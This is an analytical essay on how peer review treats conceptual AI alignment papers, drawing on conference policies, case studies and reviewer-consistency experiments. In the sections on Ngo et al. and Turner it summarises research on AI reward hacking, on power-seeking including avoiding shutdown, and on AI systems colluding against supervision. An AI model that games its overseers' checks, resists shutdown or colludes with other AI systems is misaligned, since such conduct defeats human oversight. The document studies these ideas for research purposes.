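ICML's reviewer instructions for 2026 cover each step between the deadline on 28 January and the decisions on 30 April. Reviewers first look through abstracts and "bid" on the papers they want to review and feel qualified to judge. ICML uses these bids as one input when it assigns papers. Bidding can help conceptual alignment papers, because a rare specialist who recognises the topic can volunteer. If one reviewer in 50 knew the alignment literature (an invented figure), four reviewers picked at random would include such a person only about 8% of the time.

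The NeurIPS 2025 chairs had evidence that some reviewers were not acting in good faith, so they relied less on reviewers' bids and more on OpenReview's matching software to assign papers. They thought this probably introduced new kinds of noise. They also acknowledged that existing reviewers may not be qualified to handle new topics, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle where a community of experts is still forming. The chairs did not mention conceptual alignment research, but this description fits it well.

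ICML's reviewers have four weeks to write their reports. They mark each paper from 1 to 4 on four criteria and give it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

| Criterion | What ICML wants to know | Possible trouble for a conceptual alignment paper |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Do proofs or experiments support the claims? | An argument in ordinary prose is neither |
| Presentation | Is the paper clear, and does it explain its relation to earlier work? | Much of the earlier work is on internet forums |
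| Significance | Does it address an important problem, and could others build on it? | The reviewer may not believe in the threat |
| Originality | Does it offer new insights, methods or theory? | A good definition can look obvious |

ICML's review criteria accommodate theory fairly well. They tell reviewers that theoretical analysis can support a claim, and that removing a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem can count as original. The descriptions of the overall scores favor experiments more. A 6 requires "strong evaluation", and "weak evaluation" is one example of a reason to give a 2. In machine learning, evaluation usually means measuring how a system performs, so a hurried reviewer may treat a lack of experiments as a defect, though a careful one will ignore these phrases when they don't apply.

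However, a paper can earn a 5 for high impact on a single sub-area of AI. A reviewer who thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched can still treat alignment as a sub-area and ask whether its researchers would use the result. But reviewers don't have to read the scale this way. A 2 for significance might mean that the paper adds little to alignment research or that the reviewer sees little point in alignment research, and a reader can't tell which from the number.

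Prior work causes a more practical difficulty. ICML lets reviewers judge whether authors should have discussed work that has not been peer reviewed, and recommends following the custom of the subfield. A reviewer from another subfield may not know the custom, as when one of Open Philanthropy's advisers discounted an idea because it had not been peer reviewed. Citing forum posts may also be risky. ICLR used software to look for references to publications that didn't exist, which careless use of language models often produces, and the software often flagged genuine references. It checked references against bibliographic databases, which tend to leave out forum posts, though it also used ordinary web searches. At least three people checked each paper with flagged references, so citing a genuine forum post was unlikely to get a paper rejected.

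ICML's review form also includes part of the restatement test. Each review begins with a summary of the paper and its contributions, which ICML says the authors should generally agree with. However, a reviewer can summarise a theorem correctly without knowing why anyone wants it, and the authors see the summary only after the reviewer has chosen a score.

Reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 to 5, where 2 means that they quite likely missed central parts of the paper. These ratings are useful when reviewers recognize what they don't understand. Suppose an alignment specialist gives a paper a score of 5 with a confidence of 5, and three other reviewers give it a 2 with a confidence of 3. The plain average is 2.75. If an area chair weights each score by its confidence, the average rises only to 3.07, about a "weak reject". Area chairs don't have to average the scores, so the specialist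 can help the paper more by arguing for it.

Some reviewers may now get help from AI. ICML assigned each main-track reviewer to one of two policies, a strict one that bans language models and a looser one that lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICLR ran two detectors over all its reviews and told area chairs which ones both had classified as entirely machine-written. A reviewer who delegates the whole task brings no expertise to it, but one who asks a current model to explain an unfamiliar threat might avoid some misreadings, which is an argument for the looser policy in such cases.

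### What a reply can and can't fix

Once the reviews are in, ICML lets the authors reply, the reviewer respond and the authors answer again. Each message is limited to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. ICML asks reviewers to number the questions that matter most, ideally three to five, and to explain how the answers could change their assessment.

An 800-word reply works well for correcting a specific misreading. Soares, for example, answered the complaint that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* was too slow in a few sentences. Persuading a reviewer of a whole framework in that space is much harder.

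A higher score after the authors' reply doesn't prove that the reply corrected a misunderstanding. NeurIPS's chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange, then stayed silent or were critical in the private discussion with the area chair. ICML now asks reviewers for a final justification, which must state whether the reply dealt with their main concerns. This justification is better evidence than the score change for telling mismatched judgements from informed disagreement.

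The area chair can then overrule the reviewers. In 2025 many of NeurIPS's area chairs fought for papers that reviewers disliked, and the conference often followed their lead. Others found serious problems that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected some highly rated papers for that reason after senior area chairs examined the evidence. Their authors had no chance to respond. NeurIPS's chairs explained that another round of replies for everyone would have taken weeks. This is a reasonable way to catch errors in proofs or experiments, where the evidence is usually clear. It is riskier when the new objection is that a paper's premise is implausible, because the area chair may have misread the paper and its author can no longer reply.

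ICLR's authors had a worse year. During the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and published the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR stopped the discussion, restored every score to its value before the authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to work out how the discussion would probably have ended. It later found that decisions had followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the average paper, but it is little evidence of how the changes affected the few papers whose authors most needed the reply to explain what their work was for.

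### "Too speculative"

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) to make the case for worrying about misaligned AI in terms that machine learning researchers would accept. The paper began as a report by Richard Ngo, who followed an imagined system through three phases of training until it was more capable than people. The later version is organized around three properties that such systems might develop.

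The first property is reward hacking by a system that understands its own situation. In one experiment, a simulated robot trained to grasp a ball learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball. A system that also knew how its trainers checked its work could cheat far more effectively. The second property is having goals that carry over to new circumstances. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. The third is seeking power, since money, influence and continued existence help with almost any ambitious goal.

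The paper's examples all come from real systems, but its conclusion is about systems that did not exist. The December 2022 version by Ngo and colleagues already included a note to readers who might find the approach too speculative. One reader who admired the paper reported that reviewers had liked an earlier submission, but that the chair rejected it for being "too speculative". This account is second-hand and includes nothing more about the chair's reasoning. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference, perhaps the first time that a major machine learning conference had accepted a general argument that misaligned AI could threaten humanity's survival.

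Whether the chair's objection was a mismatched judgement depends on what "speculative" meant. If it meant that the paper should have included experiments on superhuman systems, the chair was applying a test that nobody could have met. It could also have meant that the evidence from current systems didn't support the conclusion, which is a fair criticism that people who took the threat seriously also made. The reader who reported the rejection thought the paper moved too quickly from systems with ordinary goals to systems with goals broad enough to endanger civilisation. A good parent wants money to look after their children, but doesn't want unlimited money. Similarly, the paper needed to explain why an AI would want so much power, not just why it would want some as a means to its goals.

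Another sympathetic reader went through Ngo's original report imagining how a sceptical machine learning researcher would react, and found two of its main steps less well argued than the rest. The report relied on the claim that people couldn't use some advanced AI systems to supervise others, because the systems might collude, but the only argument for this was in a footnote. An outsider could have noticed this gap without accepting or rejecting any premise about the future of AI.

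Alternatively, the chair may have understood the paper but thought it belonged elsewhere. In the version that ICLR published, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) call the work a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view instead of reporting new results. Some conferences now have separate tracks for such papers. A chair who rejects one from the main track may be judging only whether it fits there, in which case an author would be wrong to take the decision as a verdict on AI risk.

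Several things changed between the two decisions, so the different outcomes don't show that ICLR's reviewers were better judges. Ngo and colleagues had revised the paper repeatedly, posting a fifth version by September 2023, and different people reviewed it. The public had also seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the idea of very capable AI no longer seemed remote. In terms of the crude formula for an agenda's value, a reviewer in late 2023 could have given the premises a much higher probability than the same reviewer a year earlier, even if the argument was no better.

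### A theorem that went through

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a more mathematical approach to the same worry in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They posted a first version in December 2019, and NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021 as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. The paper contains no benchmark result that could explain its success.

Turner and colleagues describe an agent that moves between situations, or states, and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

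power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward that an agent starting there could collect under *R*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. A state has more power the more it lets an agent achieve under many different goals.

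Suppose that state A leads to only one final state, where the agent stays forever, while state B lets it choose among three others. If the rewards of the final states are random numbers between 0 and 1, A's power is the average reward of its one final state, 0.5, and B's power is the average of the best of its three, 0.75. If the agent has to choose between A and B and cares only about where it ends up, B is the right choice under three quarters of the possible reward functions, because three of the four final states lie behind it. If the final state behind A is being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid it under most goals.

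The proofs in the paper generalise this kind of counting to environments with certain symmetries. A reviewer with no opinion about AI risk can check them, and a conference's review form has an obvious place for such a result. But the result may not apply to real AI systems. The theorems describe what is true of most reward functions when agents choose perfectly, whereas developers don't draw goals at random and training doesn't produce perfect agents.

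Turner came to think that the paper made a deeper mistake. It treats reward as what the agent wants, but reward is a signal that strengthens some kinds of behaviour during training, and the resulting system may want something else or nothing in particular. He has said he is proud of the theorems but sometimes imagines retracting the paper, because it may mislead people into thinking optimal policies are a good guide to trained systems. He later added warnings to it. He prefers a sequel, also accepted by NeurIPS, whose theorems do not require perfect agents.

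A mismatch can therefore favour a paper too. The reviewers may have judged the mathematics well, but the result still didn't support the inference that made it important to people worried about AI. Some of those people said so before the paper appeared at NeurIPS. One critic on an alignment forum argued that nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core argument for AI risk, even if a top conference accepted it. The critic pointed out that an earlier version had claimed agents would usually acquire resources, which became only a conjecture in a later version. Informal criticism from insiders improved the part of the paper that outsiders were least able to help with. Turner agreed that one sentence about power-seeking had been badly worded, and rewrote the abstract to stress the symmetries on which the results depend.

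Theory papers from the latest round of conferences have run into the same dispute. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another large AI conference, accepted a proof that alignment has minimum requirements even under favourable assumptions. One reader suggested that developers could avoid these by pointing the model to what it already knows, because ordinary training on text gives it most of what it needs to know about human values. The author replied that the model must still acquire that knowledge at some stage. The reader answered that training on 30 trillion words or word fragments supplies about a million billion bits of information, so some kinds of information are very easy to obtain. Both can be right, because the proof sets a minimum and the reader doubts that the minimum is high enough to matter.

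### Poorly chosen reviewers or poorly written papers?

People who think conferences treat conceptual alignment work badly usually say that reviewers know little about alignment and are used to rewarding better benchmark scores. The other explanation is that the papers deserve rejection because they are loosely argued, leave out earlier research and are written for readers who already agree.

Sebastian Farquhar, an alignment researcher, attributed the fact that alignment researchers mostly don't submit to peer-reviewed venues to problems with both the venues and the researchers. According to Farquhar, the venues are slow, and a wait of about four months counts as good. They have few reviewers who are experts in alignment, so reviews are poor and dwell on distractions, and many reviewers make little effort. Farquhar added that many alignment researchers have never learned to write the kind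 of machine learning paper that gets accepted, and that bad experiences at conferences put them off.

Farquhar did not think researchers could rely on comments from colleagues alone. Researchers will tend to seek too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is unpleasant to receive and takes work to use, so they can still need reviewers even if they agree with every complaint about them. Farquhar feared a community of small groups that each feel good about their own work, ignore other people's concerns and make serious logical mistakes because they are in a hurry.

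Some of the diagnosis is out of date. ICML's 2026 timetable allowed 92 days from the paper deadline to the decision, which is faster than Farquhar's standard for a good venue but slow for someone who expects very capable AI within a few years. NeurIPS's chairs described the same shortage of experts for new topics in general. There is also some evidence of low effort, since ICLR had to look for reviews written entirely by a language model.

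Remarks by the researchers who write these papers support the case that the papers are to blame. Ngo and colleagues say that earlier writing on the alignment problem was mostly informal and engaged little with deep learning research. When Ngo published the original report, it still lacked academic references, and he offered to pay somebody to add them. Turner has admitted that he was once bad at writing academic papers. These are partly problems of form, but presentation is one of ICML's four criteria, and reviewers can't tell what is new in a paper if they can't find the relevant earlier work in it.

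Neither explanation fits both of the older cases neatly. If reviewers valued only experiments, they would have rejected Turner's theorems. If they couldn't understand alignment, Ngo and colleagues would have had trouble with the reviewers, but the reported obstacle was a chair. The cases fit better with the narrower idea that conferences can evaluate a conceptual paper when its claims come in a form outsiders know how to check. A proof qualifies, but a chain of plausible steps about future systems is much harder to judge, however carefully written.

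If so, conferences give alignment researchers a reason to prove things. That can be healthy, since a formal definition may expose confusion that prose hides, but it can also draw people towards tidy problems instead of important ones. Turner wrote that during his doctorate he had cared too much about being safe from criticism, and had stayed with familiar problems partly because it felt good to finish theorems. He thought he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier. He blamed his own insecurity, not conference reviewers, but their approval would not have corrected it. Salamon worried that pressure to be clear could distort MIRI's choice of topics, and the same concern applies to academic careers.

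### Why a few cases can't settle it

A rejection from a leading conference needs no special explanation. At NeurIPS's 2025 acceptance rate, a paper with average prospects has about a 75% chance of rejection. If decisions are independent, an author who submits three such papers has a 43% chance that all three will be rejected. An alignment researcher with that record might reasonably suspect prejudice, but a researcher in any other field with the same record might too.

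The cases that become known are also a poor sample. ICML publishes the reviews of every accepted paper, but publishes those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Suppose ICML receives 100 conceptual alignment papers, accepts 25, and gets permission to publish the reviews of 15 rejected ones. The public record would then contain 40 papers, 62.5% of them accepted, although the true acceptance rate would be 25%. Authors who complain online about unfair reviews distort the picture in the opposite direction. Famous papers such as the two above are also unusual, because their authors kept improving them for years and had many knowledgeable readers.

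Nobody appears to have published a comparison of acceptance rates for conceptual and empirical alignment papers. ICLR would be the natural place to attempt one, because it has traditionally published the reviews of rejected papers as well. The result would depend on how withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR reported an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all submissions for 2026, but authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the rate among papers that received a decision was 39%. If researchers withdraw conceptual papers more readily after discouraging reviews, as Farquhar's account suggests they might, leaving out the withdrawals would hide part of the difference.

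Conceptual alignment research is also a small field. A study would need about 290 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between acceptance rates of 30% and 20%. It would probably have to pool several years in which reviewers' attitudes to AI risk were changing quickly. NeurIPS has sent samples of papers to two committees to measure how often they disagree, but those experiments covered the conference's papers in general.

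A lower acceptance rate for conceptual papers could result from biased reviewers or from weak papers. To find out which, somebody would have to judge the papers again without knowing the decisions. Alignment specialists could rate how well each paper argues its case, and researchers from outside the field could do the same before and after its authors corrected their summary of it. If the outsiders' ratings rose sharply after the correction, the original reviewers had probably misread the papers. If both groups still rated the rejected papers low, the case for reviewer bias would be weaker.

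## A philosophy referee's published report on functional decision theory

Philosophy journals rarely publish referees' reports, so outsiders usually learn only whether a paper appeared. But in his 2018 blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his objections to a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that he had refereed. He did so because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had not caught on among philosophers.

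Schwarz recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions. The paper had already gone through one revision and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz found the rejection understandable, since leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, but he thought a few more rounds of major revision would probably have made the paper publishable.

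Schwarz kept this verdict separate from his opinion of the theory, which he thinks is wrong. He wrote that published papers rarely convince him either, so his own doubts were no reason to reject a paper. He expects a paper to make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments, and he thought this one met only the first standard. Open Philanthropy had tried to get a similar separation in 2016 by giving its two groups of reviewers different forms, but Schwarz made it unprompted. His recommendation suggests that he meant it, because he calls some of the theory's advice "insane" and still wanted the authors to have another chance.

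### One puzzle, three theories

The public version of the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), differs in places from the text Schwarz quotes, but the theory is the same. The paper's main example is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take two boxes or only the second. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to take only box B.

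The three theories share one formula:

expected value of an act = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome if the agent does it × value of the outcome)

The theories disagree about what "if" means. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats the act as evidence about the world. Someone who takes only box B will probably find it full, so taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so an agent following EDT takes only box B.

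Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent considers only the effects of its act. The predictor has already left, so box B is full with some probability *p* whatever the agent does now. Taking only box B has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes adds $1,000. The agent therefore takes both, and because the predictor has usually foreseen this, the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

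*Functional decision theory* (FDT) treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function, which the predictor has in effect worked out in advance. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. An FDT agent therefore asks what would happen if the function gave a different answer and the prediction changed with it. The expected payoffs are the same as in EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

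FDT and EDT disagree about whether to smoke in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent won't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. An FDT agent will smoke, because the lesion doesn't result from a prediction of the agent's decision.

| Theory | What the agent asks | Newcomb's problem | Smoking puzzle |
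|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Which act would be the best news? | One box | Don't smoke |
| CDT | Which act causes the best outcome? | Both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | Which answer from my decision procedure gives the best outcome? | One box | Smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such problems to matter in practice, because computer programs are easier than people to copy and predict.

### What the referee wanted fixed

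Several of Schwarz's complaints were about presentation. He pointed out that the authors had not mentioned two earlier proposals that closely resemble FDT: Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" theory and the account in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. The 2017 version lists an article by Gauthier among works with similar ideas but doesn't compare the theories in any detail.

He also found that Yudkowsky and Soares blurred the difference between what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. If box B is empty, then in ordinary English an agent who took only that box would get nothing, but they often wrote as though the agent would get a million. Schwarz advised them to drop all such claims and to define the theory only by what would follow if FDT recommended the act.

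He called their criticism of the rival theories largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken. For example, they had used medical puzzles against EDT, although its defenders had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. In the 2017 version, they rely on the smoking puzzle for much of their argument, then call it "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. That version also contains an arithmetic error, giving the EDT agent's value for one box as $999,000 in one place. These problems don't refute the theory, but they support his complaint about accuracy.

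Schwarz also made a more technical objection about a theorem by James Joyce, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules will act as if maximising expected value. "Functional Decision Theory" claimed that the theorem covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz pointed out that the theorem requires agents to be certain, when they suppose that they perform an act, that they perform it. An FDT agent instead supposes that the theory recommends the act. If the supposed recommendation is to refuse a blackmailer, the agent concludes that the blackmail would probably never have happened, in which case there would be nothing to refuse. A specialist can check this objection without any view about AI, as with the gaps that an external reviewer found in MIRI's forecasting proof.

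The largest gap is in the theory itself. A function's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In an ordinary proof, anything follows from a falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. That is a fair reply for a deliberating agent who doesn't yet know the answer, but it doesn't settle which other facts the agent should imagine changing.

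In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation with two members of Open Philanthropy's staff, MIRI's Rob Bensinger explained that the paper left out many interesting details because it aimed to "begin to slowly bridge the inferential gap" with mainstream philosophers. Garrabrant thought most decision theorists hadn't considered the paper's underlying idea, that an agent is an algorithm and not a physical object. A simplified account may suit a curious philosopher, but a referee who specialises in decision theory will ask for the missing details.

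### When to count the winnings

Other disagreements are about what a decision theory is for. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how much its followers tend to get. They imagine a blackmailer with a computer program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse.

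Suppose there are 10,000 agents who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. The blackmailer targets all the payers, who lose $10 million in total, and nine of the refusers, who lose $9 million in total. Refusers therefore lose less on average, and an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. But among people who have received the letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each.

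Both sides can accept these figures. Schwarz considers the person holding the letter, for whom "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He granted that selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours, but thinks a theory should give good results in a wide range of situations, however they came about. He admitted that neither side could prove its view from neutral premises. A reader passed on the defence that the person holding the letter may be only hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he saw what this probably meant but didn't think it was relevant to rational choice. Nobody at MIRI formally accepted his restatement of the theory, but his objection looks much more like informed disagreement than a misreading.

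Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They concede they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz replied that a causal theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

If the goal is to build a successful agent, Schwarz prefers one that follows CDT but cares about others and has a vengeful streak. Such an agent would cooperate and defy blackmailers because it wanted to. A defender can answer that this changes the agent's goals, which the puzzles hold fixed. Schwarz also accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to become common among AI systems, so the dispute is partly about how often they will occur.

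### A miserable parent and a bomb

In Schwarz's own counterexample, a person knows that having a child would make their life miserable, but prefers a miserable life to never having existed. They believe their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the person would probably never have been born, so an FDT agent has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent doesn't and is happier.

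A defender of FDT can reply that the comparison is uneven because it gives the CDT agent a father who followed FDT. If the father had followed CDT too, the agent would probably not exist. This reply explains how an FDT agent would think, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who starts from the fact that the agent is already alive.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave a second outside judgement in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He warned that the piece was sloppier than a philosophy paper and that he was "not much of a decision theorist". In his best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a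 note explaining this. An FDT agent takes the left box despite the note.

MacAskill thinks this breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Defenders of the theory calculate the expected outcome from before the prediction is made. Someone disposed to take the left box saves $100 almost every time and dies once in a trillion trillion cases, which is worthwhile unless a life is worth more than $100 trillion trillion.

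Abram Demski, then at MIRI, defended this way of counting in a comment below the critique. Demski argued that a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that the description of the bomb implies other outcomes were far more likely. On this view, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value by the agent's beliefs before seeing anything. MacAskill had objected that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, then learned that they preferred hummus, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski answered that a policy can be "choose whichever you turn out to like", which has a higher expected value even by the earlier beliefs. The sandwich objection rested on a misreading, but the bomb objection still stands after that is corrected.

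The best reply to Guaranteed Payoffs is a case that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift if the traveller honestly promises to pay $1,000 in town. The driver is very good at detecting lies. Once in town, the traveller only loses by paying, so under MacAskill's rule the traveller shouldn't pay. A traveller who knows they won't pay can't make the promise honestly, and dies. MacAskill could answer that being the sort of person who pays is rational even though the act of paying isn't. In his view, CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, while the case for FDT is mostly about which procedure an agent should run.

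He also doubted that the theory gives definite advice. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, which removes much of the theory's original appeal. And whether two machines run the same algorithm may depend on how people read their symbols. A foreign calculator that prints a minus sign before every positive answer might be computing something else, or it might be using different notation. Demski thought such problems also affected other theories. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) takes a firmer line, arguing that one-boxing must be right once the agent and predictor depend on the same function. But Schwarz and MacAskill question whether that kind of dependence should guide a choice.

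### The paper that a journal accepted

In May 2020, the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on the same theory by Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher, and Soares. An anonymised manuscript uses a different strategy from the rejected paper.

Because intuitions about Newcomb's problem are so divided, Levinstein and Soares say it "cannot be counted as dispositive", and they open with cases on which they expect more agreement. In one, Death tells a traveller that they will meet tomorrow, and has already predicted perfectly where the traveller will go. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or climb Mount Olympus, where a conversation with the gods makes even dying worth a net $500. CDT treats Death's location as fixed, and on that assumption Damascus and Aleppo each beat Olympus wherever Death is waiting.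 A CDT agent therefore never climbs, and dies with nothing. An FDT agent expects Death on the mountain, climbs it and gets the $500.

The published paper also sets out a leading version of CDT, Joyce's, before attacking it, and answers an alleged counterexample to FDT that Joyce had discussed at length. Near the start it warns that FDT still needs an account of reasoning from mathematical falsehoods, and it considers only cases where FDT's advice is clear. In its formula the agent supposes that the algorithm has a certain output, not that the agent performs a certain act, as Schwarz had recommended. A note states that FDT tells an agent which acts to perform, not which algorithm to have, so it does compete with CDT and EDT as a standard for judging acts. The paper accepts that an FDT agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes only by eye colour. Its abstract is also milder than the manuscript's,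 saying that the older theories face "counterexamples" rather than "fatal counterexamples".

The manuscript is better presented, and it also leaves out the traveller in the desert and the blackmailer whom an FDT agent defies at great cost. It includes a blackmail case, but one in which CDT agents also refuse to pay. Levinstein and Soares therefore asked philosophers to accept less of what Schwarz had found insane. The manuscript still had the gap about mathematical falsehoods, so that gap cannot have been enough to keep the theory out of a leading journal.

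One rejection and one acceptance aren't enough to tell how much of the difference was due to clearer writing, a narrower claim, a co-author who knew the field or the choice of referees. Dewey had partly blamed poor communication for philosophers' silence about MIRI's decision theory, and Schwarz's complaints give that explanation some support. But Schwarz and MacAskill understood the theory well enough to reject it over objections that clearer writing would not answer.

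## What experiments show about reviewers and unfamiliar work

Researchers have given the same work to different reviewers to measure how much a verdict depends on who reviews it. They have also measured how verdicts change when reviewers know a subject well, dislike a result or come from another discipline. None of these studies used alignment research. Most used machine learning papers or grant proposals, where reviewers usually accept the aims of the work. Reviewers of alignment research often don't, which limits how far the results apply to it.

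### One paper, two committees

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of submissions, picked at random, to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs did the same with more papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

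| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share to expect from two lotteries | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The last row shows how often two committees would disagree if they accepted papers at random. In 2021 each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so at random they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often.

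The two committees agreed mostly on rejections. In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and the share in 2014 was also about half. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

Some of the disagreement was mild. The 2021 area chairs could mark a paper as a near miss or a narrow acceptance, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. The organisers later showed senior reviewers of the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies the reviewer thought the paper could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a close earlier paper that the other had missed.

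The 2021 rate slightly understates disagreement because it counts 118 papers as agreements, although their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 26.6%.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the quality all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. The shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so with generosity removed, about half the variation came from views that other reviewers didn't share. Lee argues in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* that experts can reasonably disagree about how to apply criteria such as novelty, so low agreement doesn't by itself show that verdicts are arbitrary.

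The conference has grown greatly since 2014, and many researchers suspect that reviewing has become noisier. The 2021 experiment found no sign of this. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about ICLR without duplicating any reviews. Huang, an independent researcher, used the public scores of 36,113 papers to simulate second committees and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend from 2017 to 2025. The method gave 21.9% when Huang tested it against the 26.6% disagreement rate found at NeurIPS, so the real rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher.

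Reviewers' scores are also poor predictors of which good papers will matter. Among 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores and later citations. They found a correlation among 680 rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, so the reviewers were better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a similar result for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In one reanalysis, panels' scores identified the top 2% of proposals but had almost no predictive value between the top 2% and the top 20%, the agency's usual funding cutoff. Citations are a crude measure of value, especially for alignment work that circulates on internet forums.

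### Subtracting the noise

Conceptual alignment papers would face this noise even if reviewers treated them like any others. If one committee accepted ten of them and a second committee reviewed the same ten, noise alone would lead the second to reject about five on average, and seven or more about 17% of the time. Noise would become an unlikely explanation only at eight or more rejections, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

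A proper test would compare how often an ordinary committee disagrees with a specialist committee and how often two ordinary committees disagree with each other. For example, an ordinary committee and a committee of alignment specialists might both review the same 100 conceptual papers and disagree on 35. Two ordinary committees would have disagreed on about 23, so the difference in expertise would account for at most about 12 of the disagreements. The totals would not show which papers those were.

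The direction of the disagreements would be more informative. Noise pushes papers both ways about equally. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee accepted 107 papers that the other did not, and the other accepted 96 that the first did not. If the specialists accepted 28 of the 35 disputed papers and the ordinary committee accepted the other 7, chance would be a poor explanation. But we still wouldn't know whether the ordinary reviewers had misread the papers or the specialists had been too lenient toward work in their own field.

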